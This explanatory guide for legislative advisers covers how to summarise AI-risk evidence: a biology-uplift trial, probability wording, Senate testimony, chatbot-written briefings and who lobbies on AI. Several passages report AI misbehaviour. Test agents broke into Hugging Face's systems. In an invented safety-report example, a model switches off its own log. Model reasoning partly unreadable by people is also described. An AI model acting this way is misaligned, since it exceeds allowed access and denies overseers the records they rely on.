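> In a randomised trial in summer 2025, leading AI models did not significantly change how many novices completed laboratory tasks modelled on making a virus. Four of 77 people with AI succeeded, against five of 76 with only the internet. So few succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further through the steps, and a later analysis suggests a modest benefit but does not rule out there being no benefit. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and switched off some of the models' safety filters. Newer models may help more than the ones tested.

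With room for one sentence, the adviser has to give up the partial progress and the safety filters:

> In a trial with 153 novices, mid-2025 AI models did not significantly raise success at laboratory tasks modelled on making a virus, compared with the internet alone, but the trial could have missed a large effect.

Two shorter sentences would be easier to remember, and both would mislead:

> A randomised trial found that AI does not help amateurs with the laboratory work behind a virus.

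> A randomised trial found that AI makes amateurs 40% more likely to succeed at the laboratory work behind a virus.

The first sentence is too reassuring. Its writer left out how sure the researchers were, so "did not detect a difference" became "there is no difference", and left out the date, so a result about one summer's models became a claim about AI in general. The second is too alarming. It relies on the 1.4 estimate but omits the interval, which includes no effect, and the main outcome, on which the AI group did slightly worse. A member could quote either sentence in debate and cite a real trial for it.

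| Fact | In this trial | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Completion of three core tasks, named in advance | A writer can pick whichever other result suits the argument |
| Conditions | Novices in an equipped laboratory, with safety filters off | Readers apply the result to trained scientists, or assume that an amateur could set up the laboratory too |
| Comparison | The internet alone | "Four amateurs succeeded with AI" sounds alarming until the reader learns that five succeeded without it |
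| Certainty | Between 0.24 and 2.62 times the internet group's success rate | "Not significant" becomes "no effect" |
| Date | Models available from June to August 2025 | An old result becomes a verdict on current models |

The word "significant" can mislead readers even in the careful versions. Statisticians call a result "not significant" when chance could easily explain it, but a legislator is likely to take the phrase to mean "not important". Where there is room, "the trial did not detect a difference" is safer.

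A one-page version should also name the funders, since aides often check them. Two funders had seats on the trial's advisory board, and one was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers. Hong and colleagues state that the funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

#### Why the date matters

The participants began with models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the trial ended, so it could have little influence on the result. Hong and colleagues warn that their findings may not be a good estimate of the worst frontier models could do, because the models and people's skill in using them keep changing.

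Developers have since become more worried about their own models. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which concerns weapons that already exist in some form. This is consistent with the trial, because the trial counted how many amateurs succeeded, while a company's threshold is a decision about which safeguards to apply. But a member who hears only that "AI does not help amateurs" would be puzzled to learn that a leading developer is taking precautions against that.

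The trial is still valuable because it was the largest public experiment of its kind, and written tests cannot measure what people can do with their hands. An adviser who cites it at the end of 2026 should keep the date and add a clause on what developers have concluded since.

### What does "likely" mean?

A writer and a reader can accept the same sentence and still disagree about what it means. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, described what followed in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), an article for the Central Intelligence Agency's journal. When a State Department official asked what the phrase meant, Kent put the chance of an attack at about 65%. The official was startled because the phrase had suggested a much lower chance. Kent then asked the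 colleagues who had agreed on the wording what chance they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent proposed tying a few phrases to numbers. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", objected that numbers would make a judgement seem more precise than it was. Kent in effect replied with the example of the Yugoslavia estimate, in which a vague phrase had kept the analysts from noticing that they disagreed.

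The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, later adopted its own calibrated language. The table pairs Kent's terms with the panel's nearest equivalents.

| Kent's term | Probability | Climate panel's nearest term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
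| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |

The panel's ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". The panel rates confidence separately, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. This distinction is useful for AI because one adviser might call a danger unlikely after many tests and another after none.

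Institutions define words like "likely" differently. American intelligence agencies use "likely" to mean a probability of 55–80%. In the biology trial, the pooled model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least somewhat on a typical task. That is "likely" on the climate panel's scale but "very likely" on the intelligence agencies' scale.

#### How readers misread the scale

In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand the panel's terms. They gave 223 volunteers sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each one conveyed. The volunteers took "very likely" to mean less probable than the panel intended, and "very unlikely" to mean more probable. Even those who had the panel's table of definitions in front of them gave answers far from the defined values.

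Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger American sample in 2012, where people's readings also varied with their political ideology and views on climate change. In a 2014 study across 24 countries and 17 languages, readers again interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than intended.

For an adviser on AI, the lower end of the scale may matter more. Suppose an adviser writes that a catastrophe is "very unlikely", meaning 1%, and the member takes that to mean 15%. Neither of them would know that the member's estimate of the risk is 15 times the adviser's.

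Budescu and colleagues also tried printing the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". This moved readers' estimates closer to the panel's definitions and helped them distinguish the terms better. In the 2012 study it helped people regardless of their political views, and in 2014 it brought readings in different languages closer together. Some misreading remained. The participants were members of the public estimating probabilities, not legislators deciding how to vote. Still, a range in brackets adds three or four words and works much better than a table of definitions at the back of a report.

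A range also needs a basis. The climate panel's ranges often rest on a large body of measurements and models, while estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction rest mostly on personal judgement. An adviser who prints a number should give its source.

#### Likelihood in recent warnings about AI

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). One listener might take this to mean a 2% chance within five years, and another a 40% chance within one year.

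Witnesses before the New York City Council the following month were more precise. *AI风险吹哨人”作证* (高), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reported that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, put the chance of humanity losing control of AI above 50% on the current path. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI taking over human civilisation at about a third. These estimates don't necessarily conflict, since people could lose control of AI without AI taking over. Fortune's headline, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026), omitted both Turner's lower figure and the condition about the current path.

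A number can reach a legislator intact and still be unclear. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one researcher's estimate. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a letter to OpenAI in which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, attributed to three Anthropic researchers a "greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all human beings" within a decade. Hawley kept the number, the time limit and the researchers' employer. But "10% chance that AI could" might mean the probability that AI will kill everyone or the probability that it will become able to, which is a much weaker claim. If the researchers meant the first, "will" would have been clearer than "could".

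### The International AI Safety Report

The closest equivalent in AI to the climate panel's work is the International AI Safety Report, commissioned by countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Government's web page summarising it, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

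The climate panel gives governments much more control over its summary for policymakers. Their delegates approve it line by line, while the scientists check that the wording still matches the underlying chapters. This takes days, and delegates can soften a sentence that embarrasses them. In return, every government has accepted the text and cannot easily dismiss it later. The writers of the AI report don't have to negotiate their wording with 29 governments, but none of those governments has endorsed it, so a minister who dislikes a finding can treat it as the opinion of some experts.

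The 2026 edition has a full text with references, a summary for policymakers, and a shorter executive summary. Because a yearly report on AI can go out of date well before the next one, two short "Key Updates" came out in October and November 2025, the first on AI capabilities and their risks and the second on safeguards.

The January 2025 edition described three views among experts about loss of control. Some considered it implausible, some likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe. This is more useful to a policymaker than saying only that experts disagree, because the third view shows how someone could support precautions without expecting disaster. But the edition did not give probability ranges for "likely" or "modest", or estimate how many experts held each view. A minister could read "modest likelihood" as 1% or as 20%,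 much as the State Department official misread Kent's "serious possibility".

### Five minutes before the Senate

A witness at a congressional hearing usually submits written testimony and then speaks for about five minutes, so the short spoken version is backed by a longer written one. The page for the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026), a subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026, lists the witnesses and lets readers download their written testimony. The hearing followed an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

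Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, was one of the witnesses. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), the text of his five-minute talk, contains a single probability, about when AI companies will automate all of AI research: "I personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028." He kept the qualifications that matter most. He gave a date, called the estimate a guess, and made clear that it was his own. He had just said that it was unclear when the companies would succeed.

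He gave no probability that automation would end badly. On that, he said he feared that people "may not notice until it is too late" if more capable systems misbehaved, and later called the companies' plan "a recipe for disaster". A hurried aide could easily merge the two claims and write that an expert sees a 50% chance of disaster by 2028. The correct calculation needs a second number:

chance of automation by 2028 followed by disaster = chance of automation by 2028 × chance that disaster follows

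A senator who heard only the talk could not tell whether the answer was 10% or close to 50%. It would be 10% if Kokotajlo thought disaster would follow in one case out of five (an invented figure), and close to 50% if he thought disaster almost certain.

The recommendations also lost detail. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, LaCasse's article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes Kokotajlo's proposals more fully than the five-minute text does. Companies would have to disclose to third parties their incident logs, the amount of computing power they devote to keeping AI under control, and data for measuring how fast AI is improving. In the talk, this became a call to "dramatically improve transparency into the AI industry", with an example of what investigators had been unable to see. A committee aide could start drafting a bill from the article's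 account, but an aide who had only the talk would have to ask what the proposal meant.

The prepared talk also left out China. According to LaCasse, part of Kokotajlo's case for making companies devote fewer resources to self-improving AI was that it could also slow China's progress. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst both worried at the hearing that China would not slow down if the United States did. The talk therefore lacked an answer to an objection that two senators went on to raise.

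Detail disappears quickly when a finding is cut to one round number. Kokotajlo described the "swarm" that attacked Hugging Face as about a thousand strong. At the same hearing, Chris Painter, whose organisation METR had investigated the incident, gave three figures: OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. "About a thousand" fairly describes the group on the message board but overstates the number of attackers by some 40%. The shortcut did little harm, since the extra 300 probably wouldn't have changed any senator's vote. Painter's approach suits a witness whose job is to establish facts. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he told senators that policymakers need reliable information about "what we have actually observed".

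#### A short answer and a short statistic

Senator Ruben Gallego asked another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He then explained that researchers studying one OpenAI model the year before had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand. Without that explanation, his memorable answer suggests that people can no longer follow AI systems in general, rather than part of the reasoning of one model.

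Hobbhahn was more careful with dates in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), a short article for the public. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude, when asked to speed up the code for training a small model, made it 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. That one sentence includes the task, the comparison and the date of each result.

He also wrote that Claude "leads 26%" of Anthropic's internal AI research and development "at the moment". Anthropic's September 2026 post describes the figure as an estimate for August, based on ratings by the company's own models, and says that people supervised the work. Without those details, a senator might think that a quarter of the company's research now runs without people and that an outsider had measured it.

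## Can AI systems write the briefings?

Aides in Congress already use chatbots to write parts of their briefings. They ask for summaries of bills and agency reports and, before hearings, for the main points of witnesses' written testimony. In June 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that included the words "Claude responded". An aide had copied them from Anthropic's chatbot along with its answer. "Most staff use it," Luna wrote afterwards, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026).

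Some offices also use AI for triage. A Republican aide told The Washington Post that a subcommittee had used it to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the members' questions. The choice of witnesses largely determines which risks members hear about.

A Senate committee aide described a typical routine to the Washington Examiner in 2025. The aide asked ChatGPT to summarise agency reports of 40 or 50 pages, and "if something jumps out, I go to the full report". This saves hours of reading, but if the model leaves something important out of the summary, the aide won't know to check the full report for it.

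### What Congress allows

The House banned its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 and adopted it a year later, as reported in Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). It bought 6,000 licences, and staff were using about half of them by August 2026. House offices may also use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The Senate approved Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in March 2026, but not Claude. Its memo, which 404 Media published in full in *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*, lists "preparing talking points and briefing material" among Copilot's uses.

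House guidance forbids staff to give a chatbot sensitive material such as constituents' information, to make deepfakes, or to use AI for personnel decisions or for finalising legislation. In theory, staff who break the rules can lose their jobs, but nobody The Washington Post asked knew of either chamber formally disciplining anyone. Most of the staff it interviewed said they did not know the rules. According to AEI's *Can Congress Use AI*, the chambers' IT departments have offered little training because they want members to decide how far their staff should go in using AI.

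McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that more advanced tools remain off limits in the Senate. The article appeared a week before senators held their hearing on the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The newsletter Keeping Pace reports that no parliament has formally approved agents for internal use, although lobbyists already use them to deal with Congress. Most aides therefore have to judge warnings about agents without having used one at work.

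### What the Congressional Research Service tried

Karen Donfried, director of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), told a hearing of the Committee on House Administration on 25 June 2026 that CRS had tested six AI models on about 1,000 bills over two years. The models wrote 3,000 summaries, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress. Fewer than 3% met CRS's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026).

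The 97% of summaries that failed did not necessarily contain false statements. If a summary had to meet all four standards, an accurate one could still fail for dwelling on a minor clause. A model that met each standard 40% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all four only 2.6% of the time. The result also lacks a comparison, such as how many first drafts by human analysts would pass the same review. Because the test lasted two years, some of the models were old by the time Donfried testified.

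Representative Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, nonetheless drew a broad conclusion from the result, saying that policymakers "can't have a false sense of security of the accuracy of AI". That is sensible advice, but the test covered one demanding task, and a model that fails at it may still be good at finding the right page in a long report.

CRS now plans to use AI for individual steps of the work. Donfried told the committee that a tool could identify bills going to the floor so that analysts can summarise those first, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. She asked for $1.6 million a year for more specialised, confidential models and five data scientists and developers. The Library of Congress, which houses CRS, had already asked for $5.4 million for a central AI platform, according to Bloomberg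 Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

Donfried also said that when an office needs a fully cited memo sooner than anyone at CRS can write one, an analyst may phone the aide and ask what the member most urgently needs to know. A chatbot can respond with the same question, but if the aide only pastes in a report and requests a summary, the model has to choose what to include without that information.

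#### Should CRS insist on perfect accuracy?

The acting Librarian of Congress, Robert Newlen, told appropriators in March 2026 that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) could not accept a single invented fact or bad citation. Aubrey Wilson works for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) replied that no AI system can meet that standard, so an expensive platform would sit unused. Wilson proposed giving eight support agencies a total of $650,000 so that each could compare at least two products in trials led by the staff who do the work.

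Wilson's argument is strongest for bills that would otherwise have no summary. CRS published about 6,500 bill summaries in fiscal 2024, according to First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, but it still has a backlog of thousands. For a bill that will probably never reach the floor, an imperfect but clearly labeled summary may be better than none. Newlen's standard makes more sense for work that CRS publishes as its own, because members of both parties quote it without checking.

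### How machine summaries go wrong

The best-known error is a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. Congressional aides say chatbots occasionally make up bills. This is embarrassing but fairly easy to catch, because an aide can look up the bill number. Donfried also warned of outdated information, bias and distortion, which are harder to notice because every sentence may look reasonable.

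Overgeneralisation is particularly hard to notice. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee measured it in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). They had ten models summarise scientific texts and compared 4,900 summaries with the originals. They looked for three changes: dropping the limits on whom a result applied to, restating a past-tense result as a general truth in the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

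Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the scientists had, even when told to be accurate, and that instruction seemed to make the problem worse. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

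A model summarizing the biology trial with 153 novices would make the first two changes if it turned "the trial did not detect a difference" into "AI does not help amateurs." If it added that legislators need not worry about biological misuse, it would also make the third.

Peters and Chin-Yee tested models that developers have since replaced several times, so their percentages are out of date. The newer models in their study tended to do worse than the older ones, so an office should not assume that an upgrade has solved the problem. The CRS test is more recent, but its results may not apply to summaries of research, because bills contain provisions rather than scientific findings. An office can roughly test the model it uses now by having it summarise ten studies that a staff member knows well, then checking the summaries for the same three changes.

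### When the model's maker has a stake

The Washington Post writes, "Chatbots are products built by the tech companies lawmakers are in charge of regulating." So an aide may ask a company's model to summarise evidence about the dangers of that company's own models. A summary of the invented safety report might say that "in rare cases, the model did not keep complete records", without mentioning that the model had switched off its own log. That wording would be hard to call false, but few members would ask about it at a hearing.

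This conflict of interest does not prove that any model favours its maker. A model could also be too harsh on its maker, perhaps because its developer trained it to avoid self-promotion. An aide can't easily tell whether a model is biased in either direction. An aide who gets a one-page summary from a company's lobbyist knows who paid for it and reads it accordingly, but a chatbot describes the company that built it in the same neutral tone it uses for farm subsidies.

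Companies also decide what their products will refuse to write. Copilot is designed to refuse requests to criticise a party or politician, which House officials regard as a safeguard. But an aide who wants a memo on the weaknesses of a party's AI policy may need to rephrase the request or use another tool.

If hundreds of offices use the same model, they may all miss the same risk. A trusted committee aide's mistake can spread in much the same way, but an office can phone the aide and ask what they left out and why.

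First Branch Forecast asks whether Congress should own such tools instead of leaving its data and technology with the major AI companies. Ownership would help with confidentiality and let Congress decide which requests the system refuses. But the conflict of interest would remain if the system still ran on a model trained by one of those companies.

#### Informing and persuading

AI systems are also very good at changing people's minds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers.

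The threefold advantage in donations may not carry over to Congress, because legislators voting on a bill have to think about their party and district. Still, a lobbyist can use a model to write the most persuasive page possible, and an aide can use the same model to summarise it. If the summary keeps the argument but omits who paid for the page, the legislator hears advocacy as if it were neutral advice.

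### Making a distant risk feel close

In *The As-If Machine* (October 2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues at the University of Michigan described an AI tool that could make a risk feel personal to a legislator. Participants used it to write a story about their own lives in which a policy risk had come true. They first filled in a form about themselves, and the system used their answers to write an opening, predict how the event would affect them and plan a plot. As they continued the story, it suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore.

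The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding. In the story, the participant faced a 14-month wait for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, one control group read a story by an expert, and another used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary.

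| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Expert's story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Expert's story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

The tool made both risks feel closer, but it affected policy views about satellites much more than views about science funding. If scores are normally distributed, an effect of 0.54 means that the average person who used the tool supported satellite security more strongly than about 70% of those who read the expert's story did. The comparison is less reliable for science funding, because the expert's story was about a girl whose cancer was cured, while the tool's was about a delayed appointment.

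People who knew little about science funding changed their views more than people who knew more. This is a concern for using the tool on legislators, many of whom know little about frontier AI. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how close a risk felt and which policies people supported, neither of which shows whether people became better at judging how likely the risk was. Because every story presents the event as having happened, a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance could feel as close as one with an even chance.

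An adviser should not use an AI tool that writes personalised stories to help a member decide how seriously to take loss of control, because the stories would raise the member's concern by about the same amount whether the evidence was strong or weak. Using the tool is easier to defend in an emergency exercise, where members have already agreed to prepare for an event and want to find out what would fail. The adviser should then state the estimated likelihood and its source before the story begins, and tell members that the format makes risks feel closer. Some offices' rules would still restrict the tool's use. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, does not let staff upload personal information about her, which the tool needs to personalise a story.

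### What a small office gains

The case for using AI is strongest where the alternative is no analysis. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, serves in a legislature whose members have no full-time staff. She uses AI for policy research, constituents' emails, speeches and bill writing. A legislator without full-time staff can't ask a committee specialist to spend a week on a safety report, but may still have to vote on an AI bill.

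A two-person office can also ask a chatbot about a long document. The legislative assistant in the invented example could upload all 200 pages of the safety report and ask for every passage in which the model hid or deleted something, with page numbers. The legislative assistant could then ask how many times the researchers ran each test and whether the company fixed the fault before release. This would take a few minutes and could recover details that the committee aide had cut.

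Some legislatures abroad have built tools for their own procedures. Noveck told the House subcommittee that Brazil's Ulysses platform helps staff analyse bills, find relevant experts, spot conflicting amendments and produce briefings. The Brazilian Senate also invites the public to submit questions for hearings and received 69,000 in 2024. AI groups similar questions and points out unusual ones, but staff decide which to pass on to the committee chair, so they may notice if the software misgroups a question.

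### Checks that would make it safe enough

An office needs different checks for different errors, because a method that catches an invented fact may do nothing about an omission.

| Problem | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misread facts | Ask for the page behind each claim, then open it | Anything the summary left out |
| Omissions | Ask a second company's model for the most important points, and read the original's section on limitations | Points that both models and the original's writers played down |
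| Overgeneralisation | Compare who, when and under what conditions with the original | Claims that the original itself overstated |
| The maker's stake | Use another company's model, or swap the companies' names in an invented incident report and see whether the summary changes | A bias in favour of AI companies in general |
| Confidentiality | Keep unpublished bills and committee secrets out of the tool | Staff who use a personal account |

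The last check follows the *Template Congressional Office Generative AI Use Policy*, which also tells offices to confirm that their chamber has approved a tool before using it. A person should open the original document before a member quotes a number from it or bases a question on it. For a member who will speak for one minute, that might mean reading two pages out of 200.

Slotkin's office also makes unannounced spot checks of how staff use AI. An office could check finished summaries in a similar way, by comparing a random sample with the originals. If 10% of its summaries contained a serious error, 20 checks would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. Finding none would be only limited reassurance, because even if one summary in seven contained a serious error, 20 checks would still find none about 5% of the time.

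## Should an adviser inform or advocate?

An adviser who understands AI usually has an opinion about what legislators should do. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. devised the best-known scheme for thinking about whether to share it. *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics* (Pielke, 2012) introduces its four roles with the example of a visitor who asks a local where to eat. A pure scientist would explain the principles of nutrition. A science arbiter would answer factual questions, such as which restaurant is nearest. An issue advocate would recommend one restaurant, and an honest broker would hand over a guide to all of them.

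Each role has an equivalent among people who brief policymakers on AI. The examples use the invented safety report, in which a model switched off its own log.

| Role | What the expert does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes research and leaves its use to others | A researcher publishes the test result and never contacts Congress |
| Science arbiter | Answers a policymaker's factual questions | An aide asks whether earlier models did the same, and a testing specialist looks up their results |
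| Issue advocate | Argues for one course of action | A campaigner cites the result and asks the member to vote for an incident-reporting bill |
| Honest broker | Sets out the options and their likely consequences | A congressional analyst compares doing nothing, mandatory reporting and outside testing |

Briefers rarely fit one role perfectly. At the Senate hearing in September 2026, Chris Painter acted mostly as an arbiter when he gave counts of the agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in, while Daniel Kokotajlo openly advocated new rules.

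Pielke accepts all four roles and considers open advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he warns against a fifth, the "stealth issue advocate", who presents a political preference as if it were a scientific result. A researcher who told the member that the test proves Congress must pass the reporting bill would be doing this. The test can measure how often a model hides its actions, but whether reporting is worth its cost to companies depends partly on values.

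Pielke also doubts that one person can be an honest broker on a disputed subject, because everyone has biases and gaps in their knowledge. He thinks committees fill the role better. A lone adviser with ten minutes to explain AI can only approximate it.

Dotson's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (2022) questions the ideal of impartial advice. It draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that all analysis serves somebody's interests. Lindblom wanted experts to be "thoughtful partisans" who admit whose side they are on and look for solutions that their opponents can accept. Dotson's example is a Massachusetts institute that avoids fights over how dangerous each toxic chemical is by helping companies find affordable substitutes. An AI adviser who favours strict rules might similarly help companies design an incident report that takes an hour to fill in. Dotson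 concedes that this approach tends to produce small steps. It would therefore be less useful to someone who thinks that companies should stop building a certain kind of AI system.

### Which role do science advisers prefer?

In late 2018, Akerlof, Allegra and colleagues surveyed 183 experts on science advice for *Global perspectives on scientists' roles in legislative policymaking* (2022). Half of the experts came from developing countries, and almost three quarters had experience with legislatures. They could choose one or more of five roles for scientists as the most helpful to legislatures.

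| Role | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Work closely with policymakers to integrate results in decisions | 79.2% |
| Report results and interpret them | 53.0% |
| Advocate for policies they prefer | 18.6% |
| Only report results | 12.0% |
| Make the policy decisions | 11.5% |

Advocacy had more support in developing countries (27.5%) than in developed ones (9.8%).

The most popular answer is vague. A scientist might "integrate" a test result by explaining it while a committee drafts a bill, or by suggesting the wording of a clause, which is close to advocacy. The survey also had no option that matched the honest broker. Akerlof and colleagues found many participants through science-advice organisations, and only about one in ten were simply users of scientific information within government. The result is therefore better evidence of what people who work in science advice consider proper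 than of what a member of Congress wants, and it does not show which role leads to better decisions.

Many scientists fear that advocacy will damage their credibility. Akerlof and colleagues describe an online experiment by Kotcher and colleagues (2017) in which members of the public read statements by an invented climate scientist or meteorologist. The statements ranged from only reporting findings to supporting a policy. Readers rated the speaker as equally credible in every version except one that supported nuclear power. Advocacy may therefore harm credibility less than scientists expect, though the harm seems to depend on the policy. Congressional aides might react differently from someone reading a single post, because they deal with the same advisers for years.

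### Neutrality or advocacy?

Neutrality is most valuable to an adviser who has to work with the same offices for a long time. Someone who campaigns for one party's bill may struggle to get meetings with the other party, which could control the committee after the next election. Losing that access matters because aides rely on people they have known for years, as Kirshenbaum's interviews suggested. Neutral information can also lead to action, since Zelizer's briefings gained cosponsors for bills he presented without endorsing.

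Neutrality only partly protects advisers, as the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment showed, and it is hard to achieve. An adviser who mentions job losses first and loss of control over AI last, or leaves loss of control out, influences the policymaker without recommending anything.

The case for advocacy starts with the fact that members often ask in meetings what they can do, which is why Suhay and colleagues tell scientists to arrive with a request. An expert who replies that this is a political question leaves the member worried and with nothing to do. Company lobbyists will gladly suggest something, so the expert's silence may leave the choice of remedy to the industry.

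Pielke would answer that heated political issues rarely lack advocates. An honest broker can also offer a member next steps by naming three possible actions, the cost of each, and who is likely to oppose it. This takes longer than making one request, and many members will then want to know which action the adviser would choose.

The best choice depends largely on the adviser's employer. An analyst at the Congressional Research Service should present only the options, because the agency has to serve the next majority too. An academic or campaigner can present the options and then a recommendation, provided the member can tell the recommendation from the options.

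### Who briefs on AI, and what do they gain?

#### Companies

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Anthropic had withheld one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, from public release because of those abilities. The briefings covered the dangers to critical infrastructure and touched on a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had held several such briefings for House and Senate committees that week.

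The committee had good reason to listen, since few outsiders could test the models. Its chair, Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, said such meetings help make sure "Congress is asking the right questions". But the companies also stood to gain, because warning that a model is dangerous advertises how capable it is, and action against Chinese copying would protect their products. The warnings may still have been accurate, but outside experts could not point out what the companies had omitted from a classified briefing. A committee could reduce this problem by inviting an independent tester with a security clearance to the same session.

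Companies also pay lobbyists to make their case. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any Big Tech company, according to Gold's (2026) *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

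Specialist AI companies are catching up with older companies in lobbying spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, while Google stayed at about $6.5 million and Microsoft at about $5 million. These figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. They include lobbying on other subjects, so they do not show how much the companies spent to influence AI safety rules.

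Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a political fund that has backed a candidate who favours government oversight of AI, according to the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". However, a company can also profit from rules. The researcher James Andrew Lewis told the Post that regulation benefits a company "because it hinders your competitors". An aide therefore can't assume that a company asking for regulation is disinterested.

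#### Fellows paid by donors

Some congressional fellows paid by outside funders come through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. This nonprofit trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements in congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks. Its first funder was Open Philanthropy, which was also an early backer of OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a nonprofit help lawmakers understand A.I*. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and is a major funder of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry that AI could cause a catastrophe.

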